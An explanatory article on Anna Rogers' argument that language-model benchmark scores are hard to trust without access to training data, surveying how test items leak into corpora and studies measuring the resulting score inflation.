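# Anna Rogers on data contamination and why LLM evaluation results are hard to trust

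## What data contamination is and how Anna Rogers came to write about it

Data contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a machine learning model's training data. The problem is worst for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and most of the tests that researchers use to compare models are on the web too. A model trained on the test questions can score well for the same reason as a student who saw the exam paper beforehand.

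Anna Rogers is an associate professor of computer science at the IT University of Copenhagen who works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Since 2023 Rogers has argued that a language model's test scores are weak evidence of its abilities unless outsiders can inspect its training data.

### Training data and test data

Developers train a machine learning model instead of writing rules for it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit a large set of examples. The developers then want to know how well the model generalizes, meaning how well it handles cases that differ from those examples. Success on the training examples cannot show this, because a lookup table would do just as well on them.

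So researchers hold some examples back. In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) describes the classic procedure, in which researchers draw one sample, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other, and which works only if the two parts do not overlap. A benchmark is a reusable version of the held-back part. It consists of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule, and many groups run it on many models.

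Suppose a multiplication benchmark contains the question "What is 37 × 48?" A model can get 1,776 by a procedure that would also work for 38 × 47, or by reproducing text from its training data that contained both the question and the answer. It earns a point either way. That point is decent evidence that the model used the procedure if the question never appeared in training, but little evidence if it did.

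The same holds for the total score. Let *c* be the train-test overlap, the share of the benchmark that also appears in the training data, and let *p* be the share of unseen problems that the model can solve. If the model reproduces every leaked answer, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. With 30 of the 100 problems leaked, a model that can solve 40% of unseen problems scores 58, and one that can solve 90% scores 93. The inflation, *c*(1 − *p*), is therefore largest for weak models. Real models do not retain everything they were trained on, so these figures are upper bounds for a given leak. But a reader who sees only the 58 can't work out the 40% without knowing *c*, which depends on what the training corpus contains.

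### How test items reach a training corpus

Contamination happens most directly when the benchmark file itself ends up in the training data. Researchers publish benchmarks for others to use, often with the answers included, and a crawler that copies the page also copies the file. Rogers (2023) points out in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that a developer could also add a public benchmark to the training data on purpose, to get a better model.

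Test items also spread when people quote them. Papers print sample questions, and people post the hard or funny ones on forums, where others work out the answers. One well-known example of early ChatGPT output was a fable, in the style of the King James Bible, about a peanut butter sandwich stuck in a video recorder. Rogers recalls in the essay that dozens of media articles reprinted it. A later model's web training data could easily have included both the request and a good response to it. The wording may also change as an item spreads, such as when a study guide rephrases a question or someone translates it.

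Test items can also reach a model through machine-written text, which is harder to notice. If one model saw a test in training and a developer trains another model on its output, reworded test items can end up in the second model's training data, even though its developer never touched the benchmark. Rogers noted in 2021 that GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced the year before, was already producing 4.5 billion words a day, and that such text would affect later models if it got into their training data. The 2023 essay adds a deliberate version, in which a company that has a few examples of a task can generate many similar ones. It has a reason to do so when the answers to an important benchmark are secret.

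Benchmark data can also reach a model's owner through prompts, because a commercial model runs on the owner's servers and anyone testing it has to send the test there. When Rogers wrote the essay, OpenAI by default kept what people typed into ChatGPT and could use it for training. It had ended that default for its API, the interface through which other software sends prompts, only on March 1, 2023, and the new policy did not cover earlier submissions. Researchers had been running benchmarks on GPT-3 since 2020, often putting a few solved examples before each question to show the model the format (few-shot prompting). Rogers concluded that OpenAI probably held much of the existing public benchmark data, some of it with answers. Opting out protects a benchmark poorly, because a single user who fails to opt out can expose it.

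This last route is inferred from company policies. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the submitted items, if any, were used for training, and there is no obvious way to find out. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) observe in *Position* that material of this kind may never have been public, in which case a web search would not find it.

### Copies, near-duplicates and semantic duplicates

An exact copy of the multiplication question is the string "What is 37 × 48?" followed by 1,776. A near-duplicate, such as "Calculate 37 × 48", differs in a few characters or words. A semantic duplicate has the same content in different words, as in "A hall has 37 rows of 48 seats. How many people can sit down?"

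The differences matter because the usual way to search for overlap is n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). It finds the exact copy, and it finds the near-duplicate if *n* is small enough, though a small *n* also flags a lot of uncontaminated text. It misses the concert hall example because the two versions share nothing longer than a single number.

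Near-duplicates turn up even in data that people assembled with some care. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2021 study by Patrick Lewis and colleagues of three popular question-answering benchmarks, which come with their own training sets and are tiny compared to a web corpus. About 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training sets.

It is not obvious what counts as a duplicate. A worked solution of 38 × 47 does not duplicate the test question, and it is exactly the sort of text a model ought to learn multiplication from. But if a corpus contained ten thousand worked products of two-digit numbers, a test of two-digit multiplication would reveal little about whether the model could multiply larger numbers. Rogers recognized in 2021 that someone has to decide what counts as overlap before anyone can keep training and test data apart.

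### From GPT-3 to the audits

The worry predates chatbots. Rogers traces it to the word2vec models of 2013, when NLP researchers took up transfer learning. In this approach, a model learns from a large amount of text that nobody has inspected and is then used for another task. In the 2023 essay, Rogers calls the result "a decade of methodological debt".

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report that introduced GPT-3, has a section on the memorization of benchmarks. In it, OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers commonly trained large models without looking into contamination at all. The risk was greater with GPT-3 because the model and its dataset were about a hundred times larger than those of its predecessor, GPT-2, and the data included a large part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched the training data for overlaps with the benchmarks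 and tried to remove them, but a bug left some in.

The admission is awkward, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it in the report. The company had the corpus and fully intended to clean it, but only partly succeeded. Rogers also drew a further difficulty from the episode, which is that a developer who wants a general-purpose model has to decide what knowledge to leave out of training just to have something left to test.

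Other groups then searched corpora that anyone can download. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues published an audit of C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. Rogers and Luccioni cite this and other studies as evidence that common NLP benchmarks appear in several datasets used to train language models. They also cite the LM Contamination Index, a collaborative register of such findings that had 375 entries when their paper came out. When a model's corpus is secret, the main alternative to searching it is to try to make the model recite test items. This can prove contamination but cannot rule it out, because a model may have learned from a question it fails to recite.

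### How Rogers came to the subject

Rogers came to language models as a linguist and a maker of benchmarks. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues published QuAIL, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts. In an oral history of the field by Quanta Magazine (2025), Rogers recalls being a young postdoc when BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, took over NLP. The research group decided it had to work on BERT because everyone else did, and Rogers went along. With GPT-3, OpenAI had not released the code, and people could use the model only through the company. Rogers was thinking about building another benchmark but stopped seeing the point. Testing whether GPT-3 could continue a particular piece of text would tell people something about GPT-3, but Rogers no longer considered it a research question in machine learning and called it "product testing for free."

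The 2021 paper *Changing the World by Changing the Data* is mostly about data curation, meaning any choice about what goes into a dataset. Its thesis is that curation is unavoidable and already under way, because taking whatever text is easiest to get is also a choice, and that the only open question is how much thought goes into it. Social bias, privacy and security take up more of the argument than evaluation does. The paper's contribution on contamination was to treat the separation of training and test data as another curation decision that somebody has to make and document.

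ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Rogers published *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that April, with feedback from nine other researchers, including Dodge and Luccioni. She wrote it mainly for junior researchers who felt pressure to include the newest commercial model in every paper. She also claimed that such a model cannot be a required baseline (an existing model against which a paper compares its own method).

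That autumn Rogers applied the argument to "emergent properties", abilities that a model supposedly has without being trained for them. In *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, a lecture in Copenhagen, Rogers (2023) said that nobody can support a claim that a model has such properties without looking at its training data. Rogers (2024) repeated the lecture in Gothenburg the following April and said more bluntly that researchers had not established that any such properties exist and did not yet have a method for doing so.

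The lecture drew on a preprint Rogers wrote with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. The work appeared in 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, as *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*. It added to the discussion of contamination that even freshly written test questions may be too close to something in the training data to count as new.

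Rogers taught this material to students in two lectures in Athens. In *Large Language Models and Factuality*, Rogers (2024) distinguished "obvious contamination" from "subtle train-test overlap" and asked what a model generalizes to rather than whether it generalizes. In *Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) listed contamination first among five caveats about benchmark numbers and asked the students how they knew whether the models in their own projects were free of it.

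Rogers has more recently worked on data attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to the texts behind it. Rogers co-wrote a paper on the subject, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026).

### What Rogers means by "open" and "closed"

People usually call a model closed if they can reach it only through a company's website or API, and open if they can download it. In the 2023 essay, Rogers calls a model open only if people can download it, run it offline and keep sharing it after the original provider has withdrawn it. It must also come in identifiable versions, with documentation of the training data for each. Rogers counts all other models as closed.

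A model can meet this condition however much it costs to run. The essay separately requires a model to be "reasonably reproducible", meaning that its creators publish enough code, data and detail for someone to build it again with roughly the same result. Cost does not affect this condition either. Rogers' example is BLOOM, a multilingual model that qualifies because its makers released the code and documented the data, even though reproducing it would take a supercomputer.

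The clause about training data makes the definition stricter than "open-weight", the usual term for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, is open-weight. Rogers and Luccioni describe it as more transparent than GPT-4 about its architecture but not about its training data, so it is closed by the essay's definition. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo together with its training corpus, Dolma.

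Rogers and Luccioni are less categorical than the essay. They treat openness as a matter of degree, since a model's code, parameters, license and training data can each be open or not, and they think which of these matters depends on the research question. For example, they consider BLOOM an excellent object of research, even though license restrictions mean it is not strictly open-source. For contamination, the training data matter most. A researcher who downloads Mistral 7B can freeze the version, repeat the test and keep the questions off a company's servers, none of which is possible with GPT-4. But the researcher still can't tell from the download whether the questions were in the training data.

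## Rogers' argument that scores cannot be trusted without the training data

Rogers argues that not knowing whether a model saw the test is enough on its own to invalidate a comparison between models. In the 2023 essay, published on the site Hacking Semantics and in the online magazine Towards Data Science, she considers a researcher who claims that a new model beats GPT-4. The researcher must know that the new method differs from GPT-4's, that the improvement comes from that method rather than from a larger model, more data or a lucky random seed, and that neither model has seen the test. OpenAI released almost no technical details of GPT-4, so an outsider can't check any of these conditions.

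### Ability and exposure in one score

Suppose an open model scores 60% on a benchmark, and a search of its training corpus finds no overlap. A closed model scores 70%. If the closed model reproduces every leaked answer, then by the earlier formula it can solve (0.70 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the unseen problems, where *c* is again the train-test overlap. That is 70% with no overlap, 60% if a quarter of the benchmark leaked, and 40% if half of it did. Nobody outside the company knows the overlap, so nobody outside can tell whether the closed model is better than the open one, equal to it or much worse.

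These numbers are an illustration, and Rogers does not express the point in algebra. The closed model's score may be exactly right, and the argument implies only that a reader has no way to tell whether it is inflated.

Rogers grants that a score reported without the training data still shows that some combination of current methods and data reaches that level. That may be all an engineer needs, but a researcher learns little from it, since the advantage might come entirely from proprietary data. In that case, the finding is that models work best on material similar to what they trained on, which the essay calls "not exactly revolutionary".

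OpenAI has not treated overlap consistently either. Its GPT-4 report left out BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, because of contamination. But Rogers points out that the same report included results for a graduate-admissions writing exam it listed as 100% contaminated.

### The chess example

The same doubt applies to claims about a single model. In early 2023 people noticed that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly, which seemed surprising for a program built to continue text. Rogers finds this hardly newsworthy, given that the model had seen a lot of chess data. A model trained on many game records should be able to produce a plausible next move. The experimenters may have mistaken an effect of the training data for a property of language models. Rogers and Luccioni add that the moves looked plausible but were often illegal.

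The chess example is less clear-cut than a leaked test question, which can come with its answer. Most chess games soon reach a position that no earlier game contains, so a model that finds a legal, sensible move there can't have copied it, even if it learned how from a million transcripts. The presence of chess games in the training data makes the model's ability to play unsurprising, but it doesn't settle whether the model generalizes. A better experiment would measure how the quality of play changes as positions become less like those in the recorded games.

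If researchers publish a question that a closed model gets wrong, the company can train the next version on it. The essay quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought it entirely possible that a problem from one of his posts had ended up in GPT-4's training data after people typed it into ChatGPT. In the 2024 Athens lecture, Rogers titled a slide on this problem "ChatGPT whack-a-mole". When the published failures disappear, an outsider cannot tell whether the model has become better at the task or only at the published examples.

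### Why a new benchmark works only once

Rogers argues that a new benchmark written to get around these problems is basically single-use for a closed model. Once any user has sent the questions to the company, the next version of the model may do very well on them without having improved at the underlying task, even if the benchmark's makers were careful.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) measured how often researchers had given OpenAI benchmark data it could train on. It reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of these, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what people typed. These researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, some with the answers, and Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of them had opted out. Balloccu and colleagues also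 doubt that a company could filter out such material reliably, because testers wrap the items in instructions and sometimes change the wording.

The review measures only exposure, and its total is rough. The reviewers may have overcounted by assuming that a paper used the whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling. They may also have undercounted by counting only the largest amount when several papers used different amounts of the same dataset.

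The policies that Rogers cited date from spring 2023, but their main distinction, between ChatGPT conversations and API traffic, remains. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and does not train on API traffic by default. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots are trained on consumer conversations unless people object.

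API customers can also choose to share their data with OpenAI. In September 2026, according to *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, OpenAI offered up to seven free evaluation runs a week to organizations that shared their evaluation data. Some organizations could also get free daily tokens for sharing prompts and outputs. OpenAI says it will use shared data to inform both evaluation and training. These offers give labs with small budgets an incentive to share their benchmarks.

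A tester in 2026 can therefore run a private benchmark through the API and expect it to stay out of training, as long as the company follows its policy. A public benchmark is about as exposed as it was in 2023. "Single-use" describes the worst case. A company could also decide to exclude the items from training, but outsiders would have to take its word for that. In *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, Rogers (2025) gave students the example of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI had been slow to disclose that OpenAI funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to the problems, and the only safeguard against its training on them was a "verbal agreement".

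### The demanding definition of "emergent"

Publishing the corpus would address much of the complaint so far. Rogers and Luccioni (2024) go further when they discuss "emergent" abilities. In the strictest sense, an ability is emergent if the model was not exposed to training data for it. Proving this would require showing that the corpus contained no evidence the model could have based its output on.

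Other definitions of "emergent" are weaker. Some researchers apply the word to anything a model learned in training. Others, like Jason Wei in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, apply it to abilities that large models have and small ones lack, but Rogers and Luccioni object that a larger model would also learn more from leaked data.

The demanding sense of emergence is worth the trouble because it is close to what researchers hope for when they talk about generalization. Rogers presented a survey of 220 NLP researchers and PhD students. Most treated emergence as roughly the same as generalization, and most did not believe that language models have emergent properties.

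Nobody can give the proof for a model with a secret corpus, and Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can yet give it for a model with an open one either. Searching a corpus for copies of a question is feasible, but it doesn't find everything else that might have helped with the answer. They knew of no method for relating a model's output to the amount and kinds of evidence behind it. Until one exists, they regard emergent abilities in this sense as "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)".

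It is also hard to decide what such a search should look for. Rogers asked the Athens students when they would count GPT-3's handling of French as emergent. It might be enough for the training corpus to contain no parallel texts (the same text in French and another language), or the corpus might also have to lack translated word lists, all word lists, or any French. A model trained on no French could hardly translate into it, so the strictest criterion rules the ability out. The looser criteria are all defensible, and a researcher has to choose one before claiming that the ability is emergent.

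### Why a newly written test may not be new

Rogers and Luccioni argue that a newly written test question may be a semantic duplicate of one in the training data, even though its exact wording can't be in a corpus collected earlier. Researchers can do little more than look for exact matches between test and training data, so they may not notice the duplicate.

Their main example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. Bubeck's group knew about contamination, so they wrote new test cases, checked them against public web data and tried altered versions. They concluded that GPT-4 had a very advanced level of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Two other studies from 2023, one by Maarten Sap and colleagues and one by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion.

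Rewording a test may not be enough, as theory of mind tests show. In a classic example, someone puts an object in a basket and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to a box. The question is where the first person will look for it. Psychologists have discussed this story for decades. If a writer changes the basket and box to two folders on a shared drive, a search for matching words will not link the new version to the old one, but a model could still answer by following the old plot.

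But the disagreement between the studies does not show that this happened. Different tests of theory of mind may differ in difficulty, and nobody outside OpenAI could search GPT-4's corpus for the plot. The case is good evidence that a carefully made new test can support a conclusion that other tests contradict, but much weaker evidence that hidden overlap was the cause.

The 2023 essay considers a bolder proposal, testing models on examples so strange that nobody could have written anything like them. Rogers doubts this would help. A model might process very artificial input differently from real data, so the result would reveal little about normal use. The tester would also need to be more original than the many people who had spent months trying odd requests on ChatGPT. An unusual combination can also have familiar parts. The fable about a peanut butter sandwich in a video recorder requires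 a biblical style, some knowledge of what gets stuck in such machines, and instructions for getting it out. How impressive each part is depends on what the training data contained, as does the ability to combine them.

Rogers found a small demonstration by accident, when someone trying to reproduce the fable typed "CVR" for "VCR". ChatGPT gave generic advice on wiping something sticky off an electrical device, which doesn't help someone who needs to pull out a sandwich. It gave the same advice after the typo was corrected, though its King James style was good throughout. Rogers takes this as a sign that the training data covered the style well but that ChatGPT didn't understand the practical problem. It's a nice observation, but one typo on one chatbot in 2023 is weak evidence.

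### Can anyone meet the standard?

One objection is that no result could ever persuade Rogers that a model has an emergent ability if a secret corpus rules out the proof, an open corpus does not make it possible, and newly written questions do not count as new. Rogers answers at the end of both Athens lectures that researchers may work from hypotheses and assumptions, "but they need to be stated as such". For instance, a paper could report that a model solved 80% of a set of new puzzles, and state the assumption that the corpus held nothing closer to them than ordinary puzzle books.

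This is a sensible rule for writing papers, since it takes only a sentence to follow and shows the reader where the conclusion could fail. But it is an inadequate reply to the objection, because it gives no way to tell a well-supported assumption from a poor one, or to turn either into a finding. The definition also has a problem. Some of a model's training data will always have contributed to its abilities, so the demanding sense, taken literally, excludes every case in advance. No learner could pass such a test, so failing it is no criticism of language models.

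A more useful standard would specify which evidence must be missing from the training data. Researchers can now apply such a standard to small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from English Wikipedia and tested them on 15 grammatical patterns. One item tests whether a model prefers "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each pattern, the researchers used hand-written rules to identify the sentences that contained it directly. They then estimated which of the other sentences had most shaped the model's preference, by comparing how each sentence changes the model's parameters with the change that would improve the model's grammar.

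To check the estimates, they removed the 60,000 most influential of these indirect sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models from scratch. Accuracy fell more than when they removed 60,000 comparable sentences at random. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points.

Rogers and Luccioni had called for detailed studies of this kind. The result supports them insofar as the models' grammar depended on evidence that someone could find in the corpus. But much of that evidence consisted of sentences that do not contain the pattern, and learning from those is generalization in the ordinary sense. Researchers can use the method to find support in a corpus but not to prove that there is none, and the retraining that makes it convincing would be far too expensive for a model of commercial size.

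Another approach is to train a model on a corpus that could not contain the skill being tested. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained models only on text from before 1931 and asked them to write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades later. The models solved some of the problems when given a few sample programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the samples. For example, one model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

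Even this corpus was not perfectly clean. The largest model could produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so the date filter had let later text through. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their own historical corpus more strictly and still found it hard to eliminate such leaks completely. A few misdated documents are unlikely to explain the Python results, though. The sample programs in the prompt are a more likely source of help, and anyone can inspect them. Experiments like these can't satisfy the literal definition, but they make a specific assumption about the corpus much easier to believe, as does a proof that settles a previously unsolved problem.

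### Flaws that an open corpus would not cure

In the 2025 lecture, Rogers also gives reasons for distrust that don't involve secrecy about training data. Rogers notes that researchers usually choose a prompt's wording by testing several versions on held-out data. A paper may then report that a model needed only five solved examples, when the researchers used many more to find the prompt. Performance is worse in a true few-shot setting, where they have only the five. Few-shot scores can also understate what is possible. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark with a few examples in the prompt, while RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, scored 84.6 after extra training on the tasks.

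Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Rogers cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each received a score with independent, normally distributed error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so choosing the best was not all luck, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 26 cannot correct for this bias.

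The last caveat in the lecture concerns benchmarks that supposedly measure "general" ability. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, was designed as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding. Rogers contrasted this with a 2021 critique by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued that a real test of general ability would select its tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of that ability. The tasks they found looked more like "samples of convenience". Rogers, who had helped to build the QuAIL benchmark, questioned it too, asking the students whether its questions represented question answering in general and what a principled sample would look like.

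## How much leaked data raise scores, and what success on new problems shows

A reader could accept Rogers' argument about any single score and still think that contamination matters less than it did in 2023. On this view, it is an ordinary measurement error that researchers can correct by finding the leaked questions in the training corpus and subtracting the points they added or, if they don't have the corpus, avoid by writing new questions. The larger question of whether language models do more than repeat what they have read no longer depends on benchmarks. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, and they matched professional forecasters on events that had not happened yet, so they could not have copied the answers from their training data.

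The evidence from new problems holds up well. The idea that contamination is an error one can simply subtract does not.

### Subtracting the leaked questions

The usual way to estimate how much leaked data raises a model's score is to take its score on the whole benchmark and subtract its score on the clean part, meaning the questions that a search of the training corpus did not flag. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) named this difference the "estimated performance gain" in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers had already made the same comparison for GPT-3 under another name.

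Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a search flags 300 of them as leaked. The model gets 270 of those right, and 420 of the other 700. It scores 69% overall and 60% on the questions that weren't flagged, so the estimated gain from leakage is 9 points. Now suppose the search missed 100 leaked questions, and the model got 90 of them right. That leaves 600 clean questions, of which the model got 330 right, so its clean score is 55% and the gain is 14 points, 5 more than the searchers would report.

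The gap also doesn't prove that the leak raised the score, because leaked questions may be easier than the rest. If the 300 flagged questions are popular trivia, the model might have got 270 of them right without having seen any, and the true inflation would be zero. Singh and colleagues accept that such comparisons only show a correlation.

One study applied four kinds of n-gram matching to 13 benchmarks and seven models. Four of the models were sizes of Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, and three belonged to Pythia, a family trained on a public corpus called the Pile. For eight of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions were flagged as matching text in the Llama corpus. Leaked data raised the largest Llama model's score by an estimated 18 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 25 points on the reasoning tasks of Big Bench Hard. For the Pythia models, which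 are smaller, the gains ranged from about 2 to 8 points. On two benchmarks, up to half of the questions were flagged, but the models showed no measurable gain.

Developers had mostly reported that leaked data had negligible effects on their own models' scores, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the settings used to search for it. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, requiring runs of ten matching tokens instead of eight cut the share of questions with any overlap from 68% to 34%. The missed questions included some that the leak had apparently helped models answer. But Singh and colleagues also picked, for each model and benchmark, the cutoff that produced the statistically clearest effect. This tends to exaggerate the effect, so their figures are probably on the high side for what word matching can find.

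In about half of their comparisons, Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same leaked material, presumably because they retain more of it, although in theory weak models should gain the most. The larger models gained less on benchmarks where they already did very well. So researchers can't work out a correction for one model and apply it to another.

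*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (ICML 2026) avoids the problem of easy questions by creating the leak on purpose. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text to which they had added varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, and the researchers attribute the rise to memorization rather than better mathematics. This is causal evidence that leaked questions raise scores, but the largest model had only 344 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards.

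### Training on reworded questions

Searches for shared wording cannot find semantic duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for them in the training data of Olmo 3, a later version of the Allen Institute's open model. The researchers converted text into embeddings, lists of numbers that put passages with similar meanings close together. They used a 1% sample of the text from the first and longest stage of training and all of the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They then used a language model to judge which of the passages closest to each benchmark question were duplicates.

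Researchers found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single filter that developers use to clean their data removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a duplicate can be ordinary code that a model ought to learn from. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the corpus is another function that does this. Any decent collection of Python code contains one. The judging is also a weak point, since the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a check against 190 hand-labeled pairs. At that rate, checking 100 unrelated passages per problem would produce at least one false match for almost every problem. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs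 and presumably rejected many of these false matches. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge also missed real duplicates and they left most of the corpus unsearched, but whether that is right depends on how accurate the second check was.

In the more important experiment, which used controlled training, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 further on one half, using either exact copies or reworded versions of the questions, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

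| Gain in points | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: unseen half | Reworded: trained half | Reworded: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic | 11.5 | 6.5 | little or none | little or none |
| MBPP | 17 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The MuSR result shows a problem with the subtraction method. The model gained about 20 points on questions it had never seen in any form, so its score on the "clean" half was as inflated as its score on the other half. Subtracting one from the other would have given an estimated performance gain of roughly zero.

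Whether this counts as inflation depends on whether the model got better at reasoning or only at MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues think it got better only at MuSR, which they call shallow generalization, because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. But their comparison tests are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the other set of detective puzzles, where guessing gets about 24%, so that test may be too hard to show an improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, the HumanEval score also rose from 55% to 67% after training on reworded MBPP exercises, which is what we would expect from genuine learning. The experiment is good evidence that a score can rise without the model having seen the questions, but weaker evidence that the improvement is limited to the benchmark.

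Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to use a realistic share of duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate a given benchmark question. At that rate, the score on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and in two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are widespread, and they found no duplicates of MuSR in the corpus. The paper's earlier version also reported a gain of only 5.6 points for Olmo 3 and none for the one Qwen model it covered.

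Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's later training datasets, although the Olmo team reported results on that benchmark. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could catch it only because the corpus is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose training data nobody can search.

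### Writing the test again

Without access to a model's training data, researchers can still write a fresh version of a test and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school math problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to GSM8k in number of steps and size of answers. People solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so a drop in a model's score would be hard to blame on difficulty.

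The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Most Phi and Mistral models scored lower on them, whatever their size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. Even the models whose scores dropped could do a good deal of real arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

A model whose training data included test problems may still score only slightly lower on new ones. If it can solve 95% of unseen problems, training on the entire test can raise its score by at most 5 points. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for that model alone.

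Leaked questions didn't fully explain the lower scores on new problems either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' published training corpus contained a few GSM8k problems, yet their scores hardly dropped. Another model's score dropped a lot, though there was little sign that it had been trained on the problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may collect training data that resemble a benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it.

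Other comparisons give similarly mixed results. In *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* (2023), GPT models' success on programming problems varied with each problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as one would expect if older, widely copied problems had leaked. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), altering GSM8k questions lowered one small model's score by 6 points and GPT-4o's by about 1. Two other models scored 2 points higher on the altered questions, so gaps of a point or two are hard to tell from noise.

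Newer results suggest that the problem persists in strong models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points after slight changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, including a fall from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Slight changes can also make a task harder, so the drops alone don't prove overfitting. As more direct evidence of contamination, some models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

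### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI put the set together in 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it.

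OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". This conclusion, from a company that makes closed models, is close to what Rogers had argued about them.

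OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4% (about 82) of the 138 benchmark tasks it audited, all of which one of its models had often failed. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions or checked for things the task description never mentioned. For example, one test required a parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 inferred that it might need this parameter by using information from its training about roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

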